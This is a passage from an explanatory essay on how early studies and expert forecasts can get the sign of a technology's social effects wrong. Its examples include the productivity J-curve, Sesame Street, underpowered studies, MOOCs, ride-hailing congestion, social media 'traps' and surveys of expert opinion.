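Here g_I is the growth of the uncounted investment, and g_U is the growth of the uncounted capital it builds, such as new procedures and skills. The weights *a* and *b* reflect how large each is relative to the economy. Early on, firms rapidly increase their investment but have little of the new capital to use, so the error is negative. Later, the investment levels off while the accumulated capital helps produce output, so the error becomes positive.

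Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to computer hardware and software in the United States. They estimated that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. This gap in the level of productivity built up over many years and is not a difference in annual growth rates.

The J-curve combines a real change with a measurement error. The insurance firm's customers really did wait longer in the first year, and the effect on claims processed later changed from negative to positive. But the measured fall in productivity came only from leaving out the clerks' other work. Someone who used the first year's figures to argue that computers make firms less productive would have had the sign wrong from the start.

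Nobody can directly observe the missing investment, which is the main difficulty. Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from firms' stock market values, reasoning that investors will pay for useful procedures and skills even if accountants don't record them. Investors also pay for monopoly power and for expected profits that never materialize, so the estimate depends on how well the method separates these from the missing investment.

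The J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that will never raise productivity, because in its first few years such a technology looks much like one that later will. An optimist who appeals to the J-curve should therefore be able to point to firms that are reorganising and say when the gains are expected. Reorganisation can also reduce a technology's benefits, as it did when authoritarian governments learned to use social media for propaganda and surveillance.

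### People act on the forecast

A self-defeating forecast causes people to act in a way that stops it from coming true. If a traffic report warns of a jam on the main road, enough drivers may avoid the road to keep it clear. A warning about a technology can work the same way, but more slowly. American television may be an example.

When Newton Minow criticised commercial television in 1961, the channels reserved for education still had little money, and many were in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, which most television sets could not receive. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to make new sets able to receive UHF. The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 then created a corporation to distribute federal money to non-commercial stations.

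"Sesame Street", which taught letters and numbers to preschool children, began in November 1969. *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2016) reports that 176 of the 192 stations that showed it belonged to the public broadcasting network. By January 1970 more than five million households were watching a typical episode. Few young children had an alternative, since only 9% of three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds attended preschool. A critic wrote in 1969 that the programme answered the old complaint that television "takes a viewer's time without giving anything in return".

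The Educational Testing Service, which develops school and college tests, tried to measure the programme's effect. In the first year, the Service encouraged a random group of disadvantaged children to watch, but so many of the other children also watched that the comparison failed, much as the HomeNet experiment did later. In the second year, the Service chose places where poor families could not easily receive the programme, and gave cable television to a random group in Winston-Salem and converters that let their sets receive UHF to a random group in Los Angeles.

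Children in these groups gained 0.36 standard deviations more than the others on a vocabulary test, about a year's extra learning. However, the testers had encouraged these children to watch, and a parent who hears that letters and numbers matter may start teaching them at home. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the programme and the encouragement.

Kearney and Levine used a natural experiment to study the whole country. About a third of Americans lived where they could not receive "Sesame Street", mainly because they were too far from a transmitter or their local station used UHF. Children who were already past first grade in 1969 were too old for the programme to prepare them for school. If the programme helped, younger children should have improved on older ones by more where reception was good than where it was poor.

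They did, and the improvement was greatest for boys, Black children and children in disadvantaged areas. The 2016 version of the study found a 14% higher chance of being in the right grade for one's age. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney describes the published estimate as a 16% lower chance of falling behind. The two figures imply quite different effects. If 80 of every 100 children would have been in the right grade anyway, the first would raise that number to about 91 and the second to about 83. The published figure is the better one to use.

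It is less clear whether the programme changed children's later lives. Kearney and Levine, in *Early Childhood Education by Television*, describe their estimates for final education and work as generally imprecise, so the benefit may have faded or been too small to detect. The census also did not record who watched, so the study measures the effect of being able to receive the programme. Even so, the study provides fairly strong evidence that a well-designed programme helped a large number of children at school.

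The critics of commercial television deserve only some of the credit for "Sesame Street". They helped to create the stations that broadcast it and the demand for better programmes, but it might have found another broadcaster without them. The show also grew out of research psychologists' new view, in the early 1960s, that intelligence was not entirely inherited and that early teaching could help poor children. The same idea led to Head Start, the federal preschool programme.

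### Why a heeded warning can look like a mistake

Suppose a critic warns that television will lower children's test scores by 3 points if nobody improves the programmes. The government then pays for better programmes, and television ends up raising scores by 1 point. A researcher who measures the effect ten years later will find a benefit and may conclude that the critic got the sign wrong. But the critic's forecast applied only if nobody improved the programmes. If the warning prompted the government to act, it could have left scores 4 points higher than they would otherwise have been.

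A critic who expects people to listen has a harder problem. If *q* is the chance that the government will act on the warning, the expected effect is

(1 − q)(−3) + q(+1) = 4q − 3

If the critic thinks there is a 75% chance of action, the expected effect is zero. But announcing "no effect" might persuade the government that it need not act, and without action scores would fall by 3 points. The critic would do better to publish both conditional forecasts, one with action and one without, because neither depends on whether people believe the critic.

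A company's response to a warning can mislead researchers who later study its technology. After people warned about election misinformation, Facebook took emergency measures in 2020 that temporarily changed its algorithm. In an experiment run during that period, the ranked feed may have looked cleaner than it normally would. A reader who didn't know about the measures could have concluded that the warnings about the algorithm were wrong.

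Anyone whose gloomy forecast fails can claim that people heeded it. A researcher can check this claim by asking whether the response came early enough and was large enough to matter, and whether the harm appeared in places the response did not reach. The claim fails for early television, which some feared would damage preschool children's learning. Gentzkow and Shapiro found little or no average harm in pupils who took their tests in 1965, four years before "Sesame Street" began, so public broadcasting cannot explain that result. Minow's complaint that broadcasters were wasting a valuable medium has much stronger support, because children did better at school where they could receive a programme of the kind he wanted.

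## How can early evidence point the wrong way when the effect has not changed?

The first studies of a technology can get the sign of its effect wrong even if the effect never changes. When better data lead experts to reverse their view, the technology itself can seem to have become harmful. The early results may be wrong by chance, or because early adopters are unusual. Researchers can also measure the effect on users correctly but wrongly assume that the effect on society as a whole is the same.

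### Subtracting one uncertain number from another

Most technologies do some good and some harm, and it is hard to tell which is greater if the two are close. Suppose researchers put a messaging app's benefits at 5 points on a scale of well-being and its harms at 4. Each estimate has a standard error of 3, so it could easily be 3 points too high or too low. The best estimate of the net effect is +1. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of the net effect is

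√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2

If the researchers had no earlier reason to expect one sign over the other, the chance that the true net effect is positive is Φ(1/4.2), or about 59%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yet the same researchers could be about 95% sure that the app does some good and 91% sure that it does some harm.

To be 95% sure that the net effect is positive, researchers would need to cut its standard error from 4.2 to about 0.6, which would take samples roughly 50 times as large. Even samples that large would not help if the researchers had overlooked a harm worth 2 points, since the true net effect would then be −1. The errors in the estimated benefits and harms may also not be independent. If people who love the app are more willing to answer surveys, researchers will overestimate the benefits and underestimate the harms, and both errors will make the net effect look better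 than it is.

Researchers could have spotted this problem in their first study by calculating the standard error of the net effect as well as of each part. A better approach is to randomise who gets the app and measure an overall outcome, such as life satisfaction. This leaves one number to estimate instead of two, though it covers only the harms and benefits that participants themselves feel.

### Significant results with the wrong sign

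Researchers often wait for a statistically significant result before they announce an effect. By convention, a result is significant if an estimate at least as far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no effect. Gelman and Carlin (2014) showed in *Beyond Power Calculations* that a significant result can still have the wrong sign when the study is too small for the effect being studied.

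Let D be the true effect, which is positive here, and s the standard error. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the chances of a significant result are

right sign: 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)

wrong sign: Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

A study's power is its chance of getting any significant result, which is the sum of its chances of getting one with the right sign and one with the wrong sign. Dividing the wrong-sign chance by the power gives the share of significant results that have the wrong sign.

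Suppose an app raises pupils' marks by 0.1 points, and a study estimates this effect with a standard error of 0.3. If 1,000 teams ran the study, about 52 would find a significant benefit, 11 would find a significant harm, and the rest would find nothing significant. The study's power is therefore about 6%, and about 17% of the significant results have the wrong sign. Even the teams that got the sign right would greatly exaggerate the effect, because an estimate smaller than 0.59 would not be significant.

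Studies of social effects can easily be this weak. In the experiments on leaving Facebook, people's well-being rose by about 0.05 standard deviations. A study comparing 85 people who left with 85 who stayed would have about 6% power to detect that effect, and about 18% of the significant results from such studies would wrongly suggest that leaving lowered people's well-being. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to reach 80% power, the usual standard in public health.

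Gelman and Carlin's main example is a 2007 claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. Among the most attractive people in a survey of 2,972 parents, 56% of first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant. But earlier research had found that even factors such as the parents' age or race change the proportion of girls by no more than about 2 points, so Gelman and Carlin expected any effect of beauty to be well under 1 point. If the true effect was 0.3 points, a significant result from this survey had roughly a 40% chance of having the wrong sign.

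The risk of getting the wrong sign falls quickly as studies get larger. At 10% power, about 5% of statistically significant results have the wrong sign, and at 17% power, fewer than 1% do. Wrong-sign errors are therefore a good explanation for a reversal only if the first studies had very low power. Exaggerated effect sizes are much more common, and the exaggeration becomes serious once power falls below about 50%.

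The calculation also depends on a guess about the true effect, and a sceptic can make almost any result look unreliable by guessing that the effect is tiny. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) instead recommends testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum size. According to Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Gelman himself has said that he sees "rhetorical value" in the calculations, but they are still a useful warning against trusting a surprising result from a small study. Before collecting data, a team can do the calculation using effects other researchers have found for similar technologies, and then recruit more people or treat the result as a guess.

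### Why early results swing

The order in which journals publish results can make early mistakes look like a change in the technology. Suppose ten teams study the same app, which has no effect, and by chance their estimates range from a large benefit to a large harm. Journals prefer the most striking results, so they publish the large benefit first. Once people believe in the benefit, a large harm is more striking, so journals publish that next. The estimates near zero appear last, if at all, and by then readers have seen the experts change their minds twice.

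Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2005), in *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research*, found that early genetic studies of the same question could reach opposite extremes. They examined 44 meta-analyses, which pool all the studies of one question, on whether particular genes were linked to diseases. When they first checked for disagreement between studies, the most favourable result ever published on the question had appeared in 22 meta-analyses and the least favourable in 10. At the second check, the most favourable appeared in 5 and the least favourable in 15. The disagreement then shrank as more studies came out. They called the early swings the Proteus phenomenon, after the Greek god who kept changing shape.

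Ioannidis and Trikalinos did not find the same sequence in 37 meta-analyses of randomised trials in health care as they had in genetic studies. Trials take longer and address a question chosen in advance, whereas a geneticist with a database can quickly check many genes and publish whatever stands out. Surveys about a new app are more like the genetic studies, since they are cheap to run and ask about many outcomes at once. Research on new technologies may therefore swing the same way, although Ioannidis and Trikalinos did not study it.

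Early trials can overstate a treatment's benefit. In a Mayo Clinic study of treatments for chronic conditions, more than a third of early trials had positive results that later trials showed to be substantially inflated, according to MinnPost's *Mayo Clinic* (2018). Even if the benefit is real, overstating it can change the sign of the apparent net effect. If a trial puts a benefit at 5 when it is really 3, and the harm is 4, the net effect looks like +1 when it is really −1.

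Anyone who saw all ten teams' estimates of the app's effect together would have realised that there was no clear effect. This is the main reason for researchers to register their studies in advance and publish the results whatever they are. Without a register, readers can at least wait until several teams have studied the same question in the same way.

### Who took the online courses

Large samples do not help if the first users are unlike the people the forecast is about. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) had millions of students within about a year, and many people drew the wrong conclusion from them.

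The hopes were much like Sarnoff's for television. Professors at the best universities would teach anyone with an internet connection, usually for free. In a passage quoted by MIT News, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman wrote that nothing had more potential to "unlock a billion more brains". The Economist's *Learning new lessons* (2012) forecast new opportunities for the best universities and "huge problems for the rest".

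The early figures for online courses were impressive. *Massive Open Online Courses Are Multiplying at a Rapid Pace* (Pappano, 2012) reported that Coursera, founded in January 2012, had reached more than 1.7 million students. An earlier machine learning course by Andrew Ng, one of Coursera's founders, had awarded certificates to 13,000 people. Among students who had taken both an online circuits course and a similar one on campus, 63% preferred the online version and only 1% thought it was worse.

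But those students had finished two university courses on circuits, so their opinion was weak evidence of how a beginner would cope. Pappano also reported that more than 70% of students in both the circuits course and another on software had degrees, and more than a third had graduate degrees. The courses were popular with people who had already done well at university, but the great hope was that they would help people who had never had the chance to go.

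*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) uses six years of data on 5.6 million learners and 12.7 million registrations for courses that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered through edX, a platform the two universities founded together. About half of those who registered for a course never opened it. Of those who did open it, 5% completed it in 2013–14 and 3% in 2017–18. Of the first year's learners, 38% took another course the following year, compared with 12% of those who started in 2015–16.

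| Learners in 2017–18 | Completed the course |
|---|---|
| Everyone who opened it | 3.1% |
| Those who said they intended to finish | 15.4% |
| Those who paid for a verified certificate | 46.0% |

Low completion is less damning than it sounds, because signing up is free and takes five minutes. Where the learners lived is a bigger problem for the original hope. In 2017–18, countries in the United Nations' top category for human development supplied 56% of enrolments and 69% of certificates, while those in the bottom category supplied 3% and 1%. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's figures show that countries in the top category accounted for about 62% of the growth in enrolments up to the peak in 2015–16. Hundreds of thousands of enrolments also came from countries in the second-lowest category. Their claim that the growth was almost entirely in the most affluent countries is therefore too strong.

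By 2018 the main providers were turning to online master's degrees for professionals, some of which cost more than $20,000. The courses had brought a modest benefit, mostly to people who were already educated, instead of the expected transformation. The effect did not change sign, since these data contain no evidence that the courses harmed anyone.

In other cases, unusual first users could hide a harm. Suppose a course raises graduates' scores on a job test by 10 points but lowers other people's by 2, because they struggle through it instead of attending a local class. If 70% of the first students are graduates, the average effect is

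0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = +6.4

If the government then offers the course to a town where only 5% of people are graduates, the average effect is

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−2) = −1.4

The course still has the same effect on each kind of student. The first evaluation measured its students correctly, but it was a mistake to apply the average effect on them to the whole town.

The best way to catch this mistake early is to offer the course to a random sample of the people it is meant to help and measure how many finish and what they learn. An easier way is to report the first results separately for students with and without degrees. For MOOCs, the clue was available in November 2012, in the article that described the excitement.

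### Ride-hailing and traffic

A technology can help almost everyone who uses it and still harm a city, if each user makes things slightly worse for many other people. The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft said they would reduce traffic because strangers could share a car, commuters could ride to a train station instead of driving all the way, and families could own fewer cars.

Some early research suggested that ride-hailing reduced traffic. One team compared American metropolitan areas up to 2014 and found that congestion fell after Uber arrived. In surveys, some ride-hailing users said they had given up a car. A simulation called the Portugal study showed large benefits from shared rides, but it assumed that everyone took part and that a central system planned every trip. Other studies pointed to more driving or were inconclusive, so experts had not agreed that ride-hailing reduced traffic.

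*Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) tested the claim in San Francisco. Ride-hailing companies did not share their trip records, so the researchers collected the positions of available cars from the apps every five seconds for six weeks in late 2016. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the passenger got out, so the researchers could infer where each trip began and ended. They combined the inferred trips with traffic speeds measured on each stretch of road in 2010, when there was almost no ride-hailing, and in 2016.

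The city had also gained 71,000 residents and 158,000 jobs in those six years, which would have slowed traffic anyway. To account for this, the researchers used the city's own travel simulation, which was tuned to 2010 and did not include ride-hailing. They entered the population, jobs and roads of 2016 to estimate what San Francisco's traffic would have been that year without Uber and Lyft.

| Weekday traffic | 2010 | 2016, simulated without ride-hailing | 2016, with ride-hailing |
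|---|---|---|---|
| Hours lost to delay | 64,863 | 79,449 (+22%) | 105,377 (+62%) |
| Average speed (mph) | 24.0 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Miles driven | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |

On these figures, ride-hailing caused nearly two-thirds of the increase in delay. Each ride-hailing car on a road replaced only about 0.31 of another vehicle, so it added about 0.69. Surveys in several places help explain why. They found that between 43% and 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced walking, cycling or public transport, or would not otherwise have happened. In San Francisco, ride-hailing cars drove about 20% of their miles without a passenger. Drivers also stopped in the street to let people in and out, and each stop on a major road disrupted the nearest lane for about 145 seconds.

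Extra cars cause more delay on roads that are already busy, and ride-hailing cars were concentrated downtown. Suppose a passenger saves 10 minutes by taking a car instead of a bus, but the car delays 300 other people by 3 seconds each, a total of 15 minutes. A survey of passengers would show only the time saved, and hardly anyone would notice losing 3 seconds.

A randomised experiment would also miss this harm, because people without the app would sit in the same traffic, much as HomeNet's comparison group ended up with the internet. Field experiments that give an AI tool to only some of a firm's workers can miss effects on other people for the same reason.

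The main weakness of the San Francisco study is that nobody could observe the city without ride-hailing. Uber's representatives suggested that deliveries or tourism might explain the traffic instead. Visitor numbers grew by 22%, but Erhardt and colleagues calculated that this added at most about 1% to trips within the city. They had no good data on deliveries. However, traffic slowed most on the roads and at the times with the most ride-hailing, so any other explanation has to fit that pattern.

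The results may not apply to cities with fewer buses and trains, where a ride is more likely to replace a private car trip. The study that found less congestion might also have been right about the years before 2014, when there were fewer ride-hailing cars. But Erhardt and colleagues think the findings more likely conflict because that study looked at whole metropolitan areas and recorded only the year Uber arrived, not how many people used it. Their own study measured only traffic, so it doesn't settle whether ride-hailing does more good than harm.

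Cities could have discovered the problem sooner by requiring companies, as a condition of operating, to report every trip and the miles driven without a passenger. New York did require trip reports, and an analysis of them also found that ride-hailing had increased congestion. Cities could also have asked passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, which is more useful to know than whether they liked the service.

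### A platform that users would pay to remove

On social media, the people harmed may be the users themselves. A student may join TikTok only because everyone else on campus has, and may wish that none of them used it. Economists usually assume that people who choose a product are better off because it exists, but this student may not be.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured both the value of having an account and the value of the platform's existence. They first asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would each need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they told students they might later be offered a random sum to do so, and would get the offer only if their answers implied they would accept. TikTok users wanted $55 on average,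 and Instagram users $47.

The researchers then described a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the university if two-thirds of students there signed up. When students imagined that the others had been paid to leave, the sums they wanted for leaving too fell to $39 and $37, presumably because a platform is less useful with fewer friends on it. Finally, the researchers asked how much students would value having all the participants leave together. The average TikTok user was willing to *pay* $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

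These answers are consistent if staying off a popular platform is worse than being on it. Call a student's well-being zero when nobody on campus uses TikTok. On average, a user is then at −$24, since that is what the student would pay to get rid of it. The same student wants $55 to leave alone, so being the one who leaves must be worse by that amount:

−24 − 55 = −$79

The student is $55 better off with a TikTok account than without one, but $24 worse off than if TikTok did not exist. A researcher who looked only at the first number would conclude that TikTok benefits its users.

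People who did not use the platforms disliked them too. A later policy paper, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83% of TikTok's non-users and 56% of Instagram's would pay something for a campus-wide shutdown. It also explains why the first evidence about a platform is likely to be favourable. Someone who joins when few others have is not joining for fear of missing out, so they probably enjoy the platform. People who join only to avoid being left out arrive later. Early users may therefore be right that the platform is good for them and still be a poor guide to its effect on people who join later.

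The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. About 60% of TikTok users would pay for a shutdown, compared with 46% of Instagram users. Some students might have disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits, so the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Students valued the existence of those apps highly, which makes a general dislike of technology a less likely explanation.

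The sample is a bigger worry because only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the others may feel differently. When the researchers asked a simpler question, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it. A student could want a four-week break for the whole campus without wanting TikTok to disappear, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the 60% figure.

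If leaving a platform while friends stay makes people much worse off, the people who did this in the Facebook experiments should have become less happy, but they became slightly happier. Perhaps adults on Facebook in 2018 had less to miss than students on TikTok in 2023. Or people may overestimate how bad leaving would be. In that case, some users could escape the trap by themselves, and the $79 would partly measure fear of a loss rather than an actual one.

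Researchers could detect a trap early by asking users what they would pay for a platform to exist and what they would accept to leave it. They could also compare the well-being of whole communities, including non-users, as the platform reaches some places before others. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges made this comparison, but it appeared only in 2022, long after the comparison had become possible.

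## How much is expert agreement about social effects worth?

When early studies of a technology are few or weak, decision-makers often ask what most specialists expect. Specialists are a fairly useful guide to what engineers will be able to build, but they have a poorer record of predicting how technologies affect people. Even when a large majority of them give the same answer, they may be very unsure of it.

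### Scoring old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technologies were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves. General technical expertise helped a little at most, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all.

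A success rate below half can still be better than guessing. A random guess as specific as "most homes will have a picture telephone by 1935" would nearly always be wrong, because it can fail in many ways. A forecast of a technology's effect can also be wrong without having the wrong sign. Someone who predicted that radio would end illiteracy was mistaken, but radio may still have taught some people to read.

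Forecasters later in the century did about as well. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from various scientific fields to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. They gave some of the highest ratings to the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to homes, and some of the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

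Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considers whether they meant this literally. They also published a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list even likelier. However, many of the forecasts were vague, and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to say whether Kahn and Wiener did badly for their time.

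They did best on computers and communication, where about 80% of their forecasts were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. A forecaster could extend those trends and ask what people would be able to afford. Loneliness and trust in government had no similar trend to extend, so a forecaster's success in predicting computers is little reason to trust their predictions about the social effects of computers.

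Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only method and time horizon mattered, with quantitative methods and shorter horizons giving more accurate forecasts. Forecasts that drew on expert opinion had the most events that eventually happened, so experts seem to be best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. This is some reason to trust experts on whether driverless cars will arrive, but it is little help in judging their forecasts about whether the cars will make cities better to live in.

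Occasionally forecasters get the effects right and the technology wrong. Pew Research Center describes a 1982 report in which forecasters expected teletext and videotex, which sent text to television sets and special terminals, to be in general use by the end of the century. Both are now nearly forgotten, but the forecasters got a lot right about how electronic information would affect society. They had probably thought hard about what people would do with information at home, and that mattered more than predicting which machine would deliver it.

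### The telephone

The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected forecasts of the telephone's social effects, many of which resemble later forecasts about the internet. According to Elon University, people expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, reduce loneliness, let people move out of cities and foster world peace. They also expected it to help doctors, police officers, firefighters, journalists and criminals.

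The forecasts about doctors and firefighters were right because the benefits followed almost directly from what a telephone does. A family could reach a doctor without sending someone on foot, for example. The forecast of world peace depended on a much longer chain of events. John Carty, the chief engineer of the telephone company AT&T, predicted that a world telephone system would make a common language necessary, which would join all people in "one brotherhood". If an argument like this has four steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The last step could also have the opposite effect, because more contact between people can lead to more quarrels.

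Carty judged the technology well. In 1891 he had already called telephony without wires an interesting possibility, and it became one of the most widely used technologies in the world.

Some successful forecasts were partly plans. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell, the telephone's inventor, wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company to set out what its business should be. A founder who forecasts how people will use a product can design, price and advertise it for that use, but nobody could do the same for a forecast of world peace.

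Pool found that the people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were journalists and reformers, not telephone developers or law enforcement experts, which counts in favour of expertise. But he also found that historians and social scientists had produced very few significant forecasts or analyses of the telephone's social effects, so for much of its history there was hardly any expert agreement to test.

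### Social scientists against simple models

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a more recent test. Eighty-six teams of social scientists predicted twelve measures of American society for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, mood on social media, and racial and gender bias. Every team received the same 39 months of past data.

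The organisers scored each forecast by its mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = average size of the forecast's errors ÷ average size of past month-to-month changes

If a measure usually moves by 2 points from one month to the next and a team's forecasts miss by 3 points on average, the team's MASE is 1.5. Lower scores are better.

The organisers also compared the teams with three simple models: the historical average, a random walk from the latest value, and a straight line fitted to past data. The social scientists did significantly better than all three on only one of the twelve measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. Overall they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public who saw the same data, although they did better on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation.

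After six months the organisers ran a second tournament with newer data and 120 teams. This time the social scientists beat all three models on five measures, all of racial or gender bias. On polarisation, their errors were about twice as large as the straight line's. They did not beat all three models in either tournament on life satisfaction, polarisation or mood on social media, which are the measures most relevant to the arguments about technology.

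The pandemic made this an unusually hard year to predict, but equally so for the scientists and the simple models. Still, scientists who had studied the subject they were forecasting were more accurate than those who had not, which conflicts with Wise's finding about specific expertise. Teams also did better if they combined disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data.

The tournament did not directly test whether social scientists get the sign right. A team could get the sign right and still lose to a model that predicts no change. For example, if polarisation rose from 50 to 51 and a team had predicted 54, the team would miss by 3 points and the model by only 1.

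In another way, the task was easier than forecasting a technology's effect. The teams had to predict what polarisation would be, which anyone could check later. Scoring a forecast of social media's effect would require an estimate of what polarisation would have been without social media, because nobody can observe that. People who forecast such effects therefore get less feedback, which is one of the main ways that forecasters improve.

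### What 81% of the experts agreed to

Some of the most specific evidence about what experts expected of the internet comes from Elon University and the Pew Research Center, which have surveyed invited experts repeatedly since 2004. The results represent only the experts who chose to answer.

In the winter of 2009–10, the organisers asked about an article in which the writer Nicholas Carr argued that searching and browsing online were weakening his ability to concentrate. Anderson and Rainie's *Does Google Make Us Stupid?* gives the two statements that respondents had to choose between. The optimistic one was that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence, people would have made better choices, and Carr was wrong because "Google does not make us stupid". The pessimistic one was that the internet would not have enhanced intelligence and might even be lowering the IQs of most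 heavy users, and that Carr was right.

Ten years later, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson reported in *Predicting the Internet* (2020) that 81% had chosen the optimistic statement and 16% the pessimistic one. PBS NewsHour had given the figures as 76% and 21% of 895 respondents. The 81% figure probably covers only the 371 experts who had regularly taken part in earlier canvassings. If so, about 72% of the 524 newer recruits chose the optimistic statement, compared with 81% of the regulars.

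The wording of the statements makes it impossible to know what the majority believed, although either figure looks like a strong consensus that the internet would make people more intelligent. Someone might have expected people to find facts faster without making better choices. Someone who expected no effect on intelligence would have agreed with the start of the pessimistic statement and the end of the optimistic one. One anonymous respondent in Elon University's *The 2010 Survey* complained that neither answer allowed for intelligence to stay the same. Another chose "smarter" but thought the truth lay somewhere between the two.

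Other questions about 2020 had similar problems.

| Canvassing | Statement about 2020 | Result | Why the result is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | The internet has made mainstream institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | A government can become more efficient without becoming more responsive |
| 2007–08 | Social tolerance has advanced significantly, due in great part to the internet | 56% disagreed | Those who disagreed could have expected a small advance, no change or a decline |
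| 2007–08 | Few lines divide professional from personal time, "and that's OK" | 56% agreed | It joins a prediction to a value judgement |
| 2009–10 | The internet has enhanced intelligence and people make better choices | 81% agreed | It joins several predictions to a verdict on Carr |
| 2011 | Technology firms protect users from government interference | 51% agreed | Firms may resist one government and help another |

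The written answers from 2009–10 were often more perceptive than the vote. Larry Press, of California State University, suspected that emotion and personality would change more than intelligence. An anonymous respondent thought that Facebook rather than Google would make people stupid, because they would absorb "factually incorrect" material from one another. The computer security expert Gene Spafford warned that false and biased information often crowded out valid information.

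Jamais Cascio, who had publicly argued against Carr, said in 2020 that he had overlooked emotion because he and other futurists had confused "mind" with "intelligence". He said that if Carr now asked whether Facebook was making people stupid, it would be hard to answer no. Press's comment shows that an expert could have seen this in 2010, but a reader who looked only at the percentages would have missed it.

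Cascio's change of mind does not show that the experts as a group reversed their view, because Vogels and colleagues interviewed nine of them in 2020 and did not repeat the vote. Carr believed research had supported him, citing experiments in which the mere presence of a phone reduced people's working memory. Those experiments do not show that the internet has made a population less intelligent. Vogels and colleagues also mention a 2019 research overview that gave some support to each side, with signs of harm to attention but also evidence that people use the internet effectively to find information.

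The vote on tolerance suggests that experts were not simply naive about the internet. In the 1990s some forecasters expected it to create tolerant world citizens, but by 2007–08 a small majority of those canvassed doubted that it would bring a significant advance. One doubter, the digital strategist Christine Boese, expected more polarisation and extremism. In 2020 she said that things had become even worse than she had foreseen, so she seems to have got the sign of the effect right but underestimated its size. A writer could quote this vote to show that experts foresaw the trouble, or the 81% to show that they didn't.

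### A vote share is not a level of confidence

Even a perfectly worded statement would leave a problem with the 81%, because someone who is 51% sure gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. Suppose that everyone in the majority thinks there is a 60% chance of a benefit and everyone else thinks there is a 40% chance. The average probability is then

0.81 × 60% + 0.19 × 40% ≈ 56%

If the two groups instead put the chance at 95% and 5%, the average is about 78%, even though the vote is unchanged.

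Pool made a similar point about his own forecasts. Etheredge (1997) recalls in *What Next?* that Pool imagined three possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. He would predict the third because it was the most likely, and would also predict that he was wrong. If 100 people with the same view each had to choose one outcome, they would all choose the third, which had a 60% chance of not happening.

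The same thing can happen when experts forecast whether a technology will do more good than harm. If 100 experts read the same evidence about a messaging app and conclude that there is a 59% chance that its net effect is positive, all 100 will vote "beneficial". A newspaper could truthfully report that every expert expected a benefit, but there would still be a 41% chance that they were all wrong. If better evidence then moved their estimate to just below 50%, all 100 might change their votes at once, even though each expert's belief had changed only a little.

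Agreement is much more informative if the experts have different evidence. Suppose 101 experts each study the app in a different city, and each has a 59% chance of getting the sign right, independently of the others. About 60 will probably vote for the right answer, and the majority will be right about 97% of the time. A 60–41 split among these experts is therefore much better evidence than a unanimous vote among people who all read the same study.

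Real experts are somewhere in between, since they read some of the same papers and have some experience of their own. If each gives a numerical estimate and ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the average of *n* estimates is about as reliable as the average from this many independent experts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.3, their combined forecast is about as informative as that of 3.3 independent experts. Adding another 900 would hardly change this, because the new experts would mostly repeat the same mistakes. Nobody has measured this correlation for forecasts of social effects, but a moderate value seems likely when only a few studies exist and everyone has read them.

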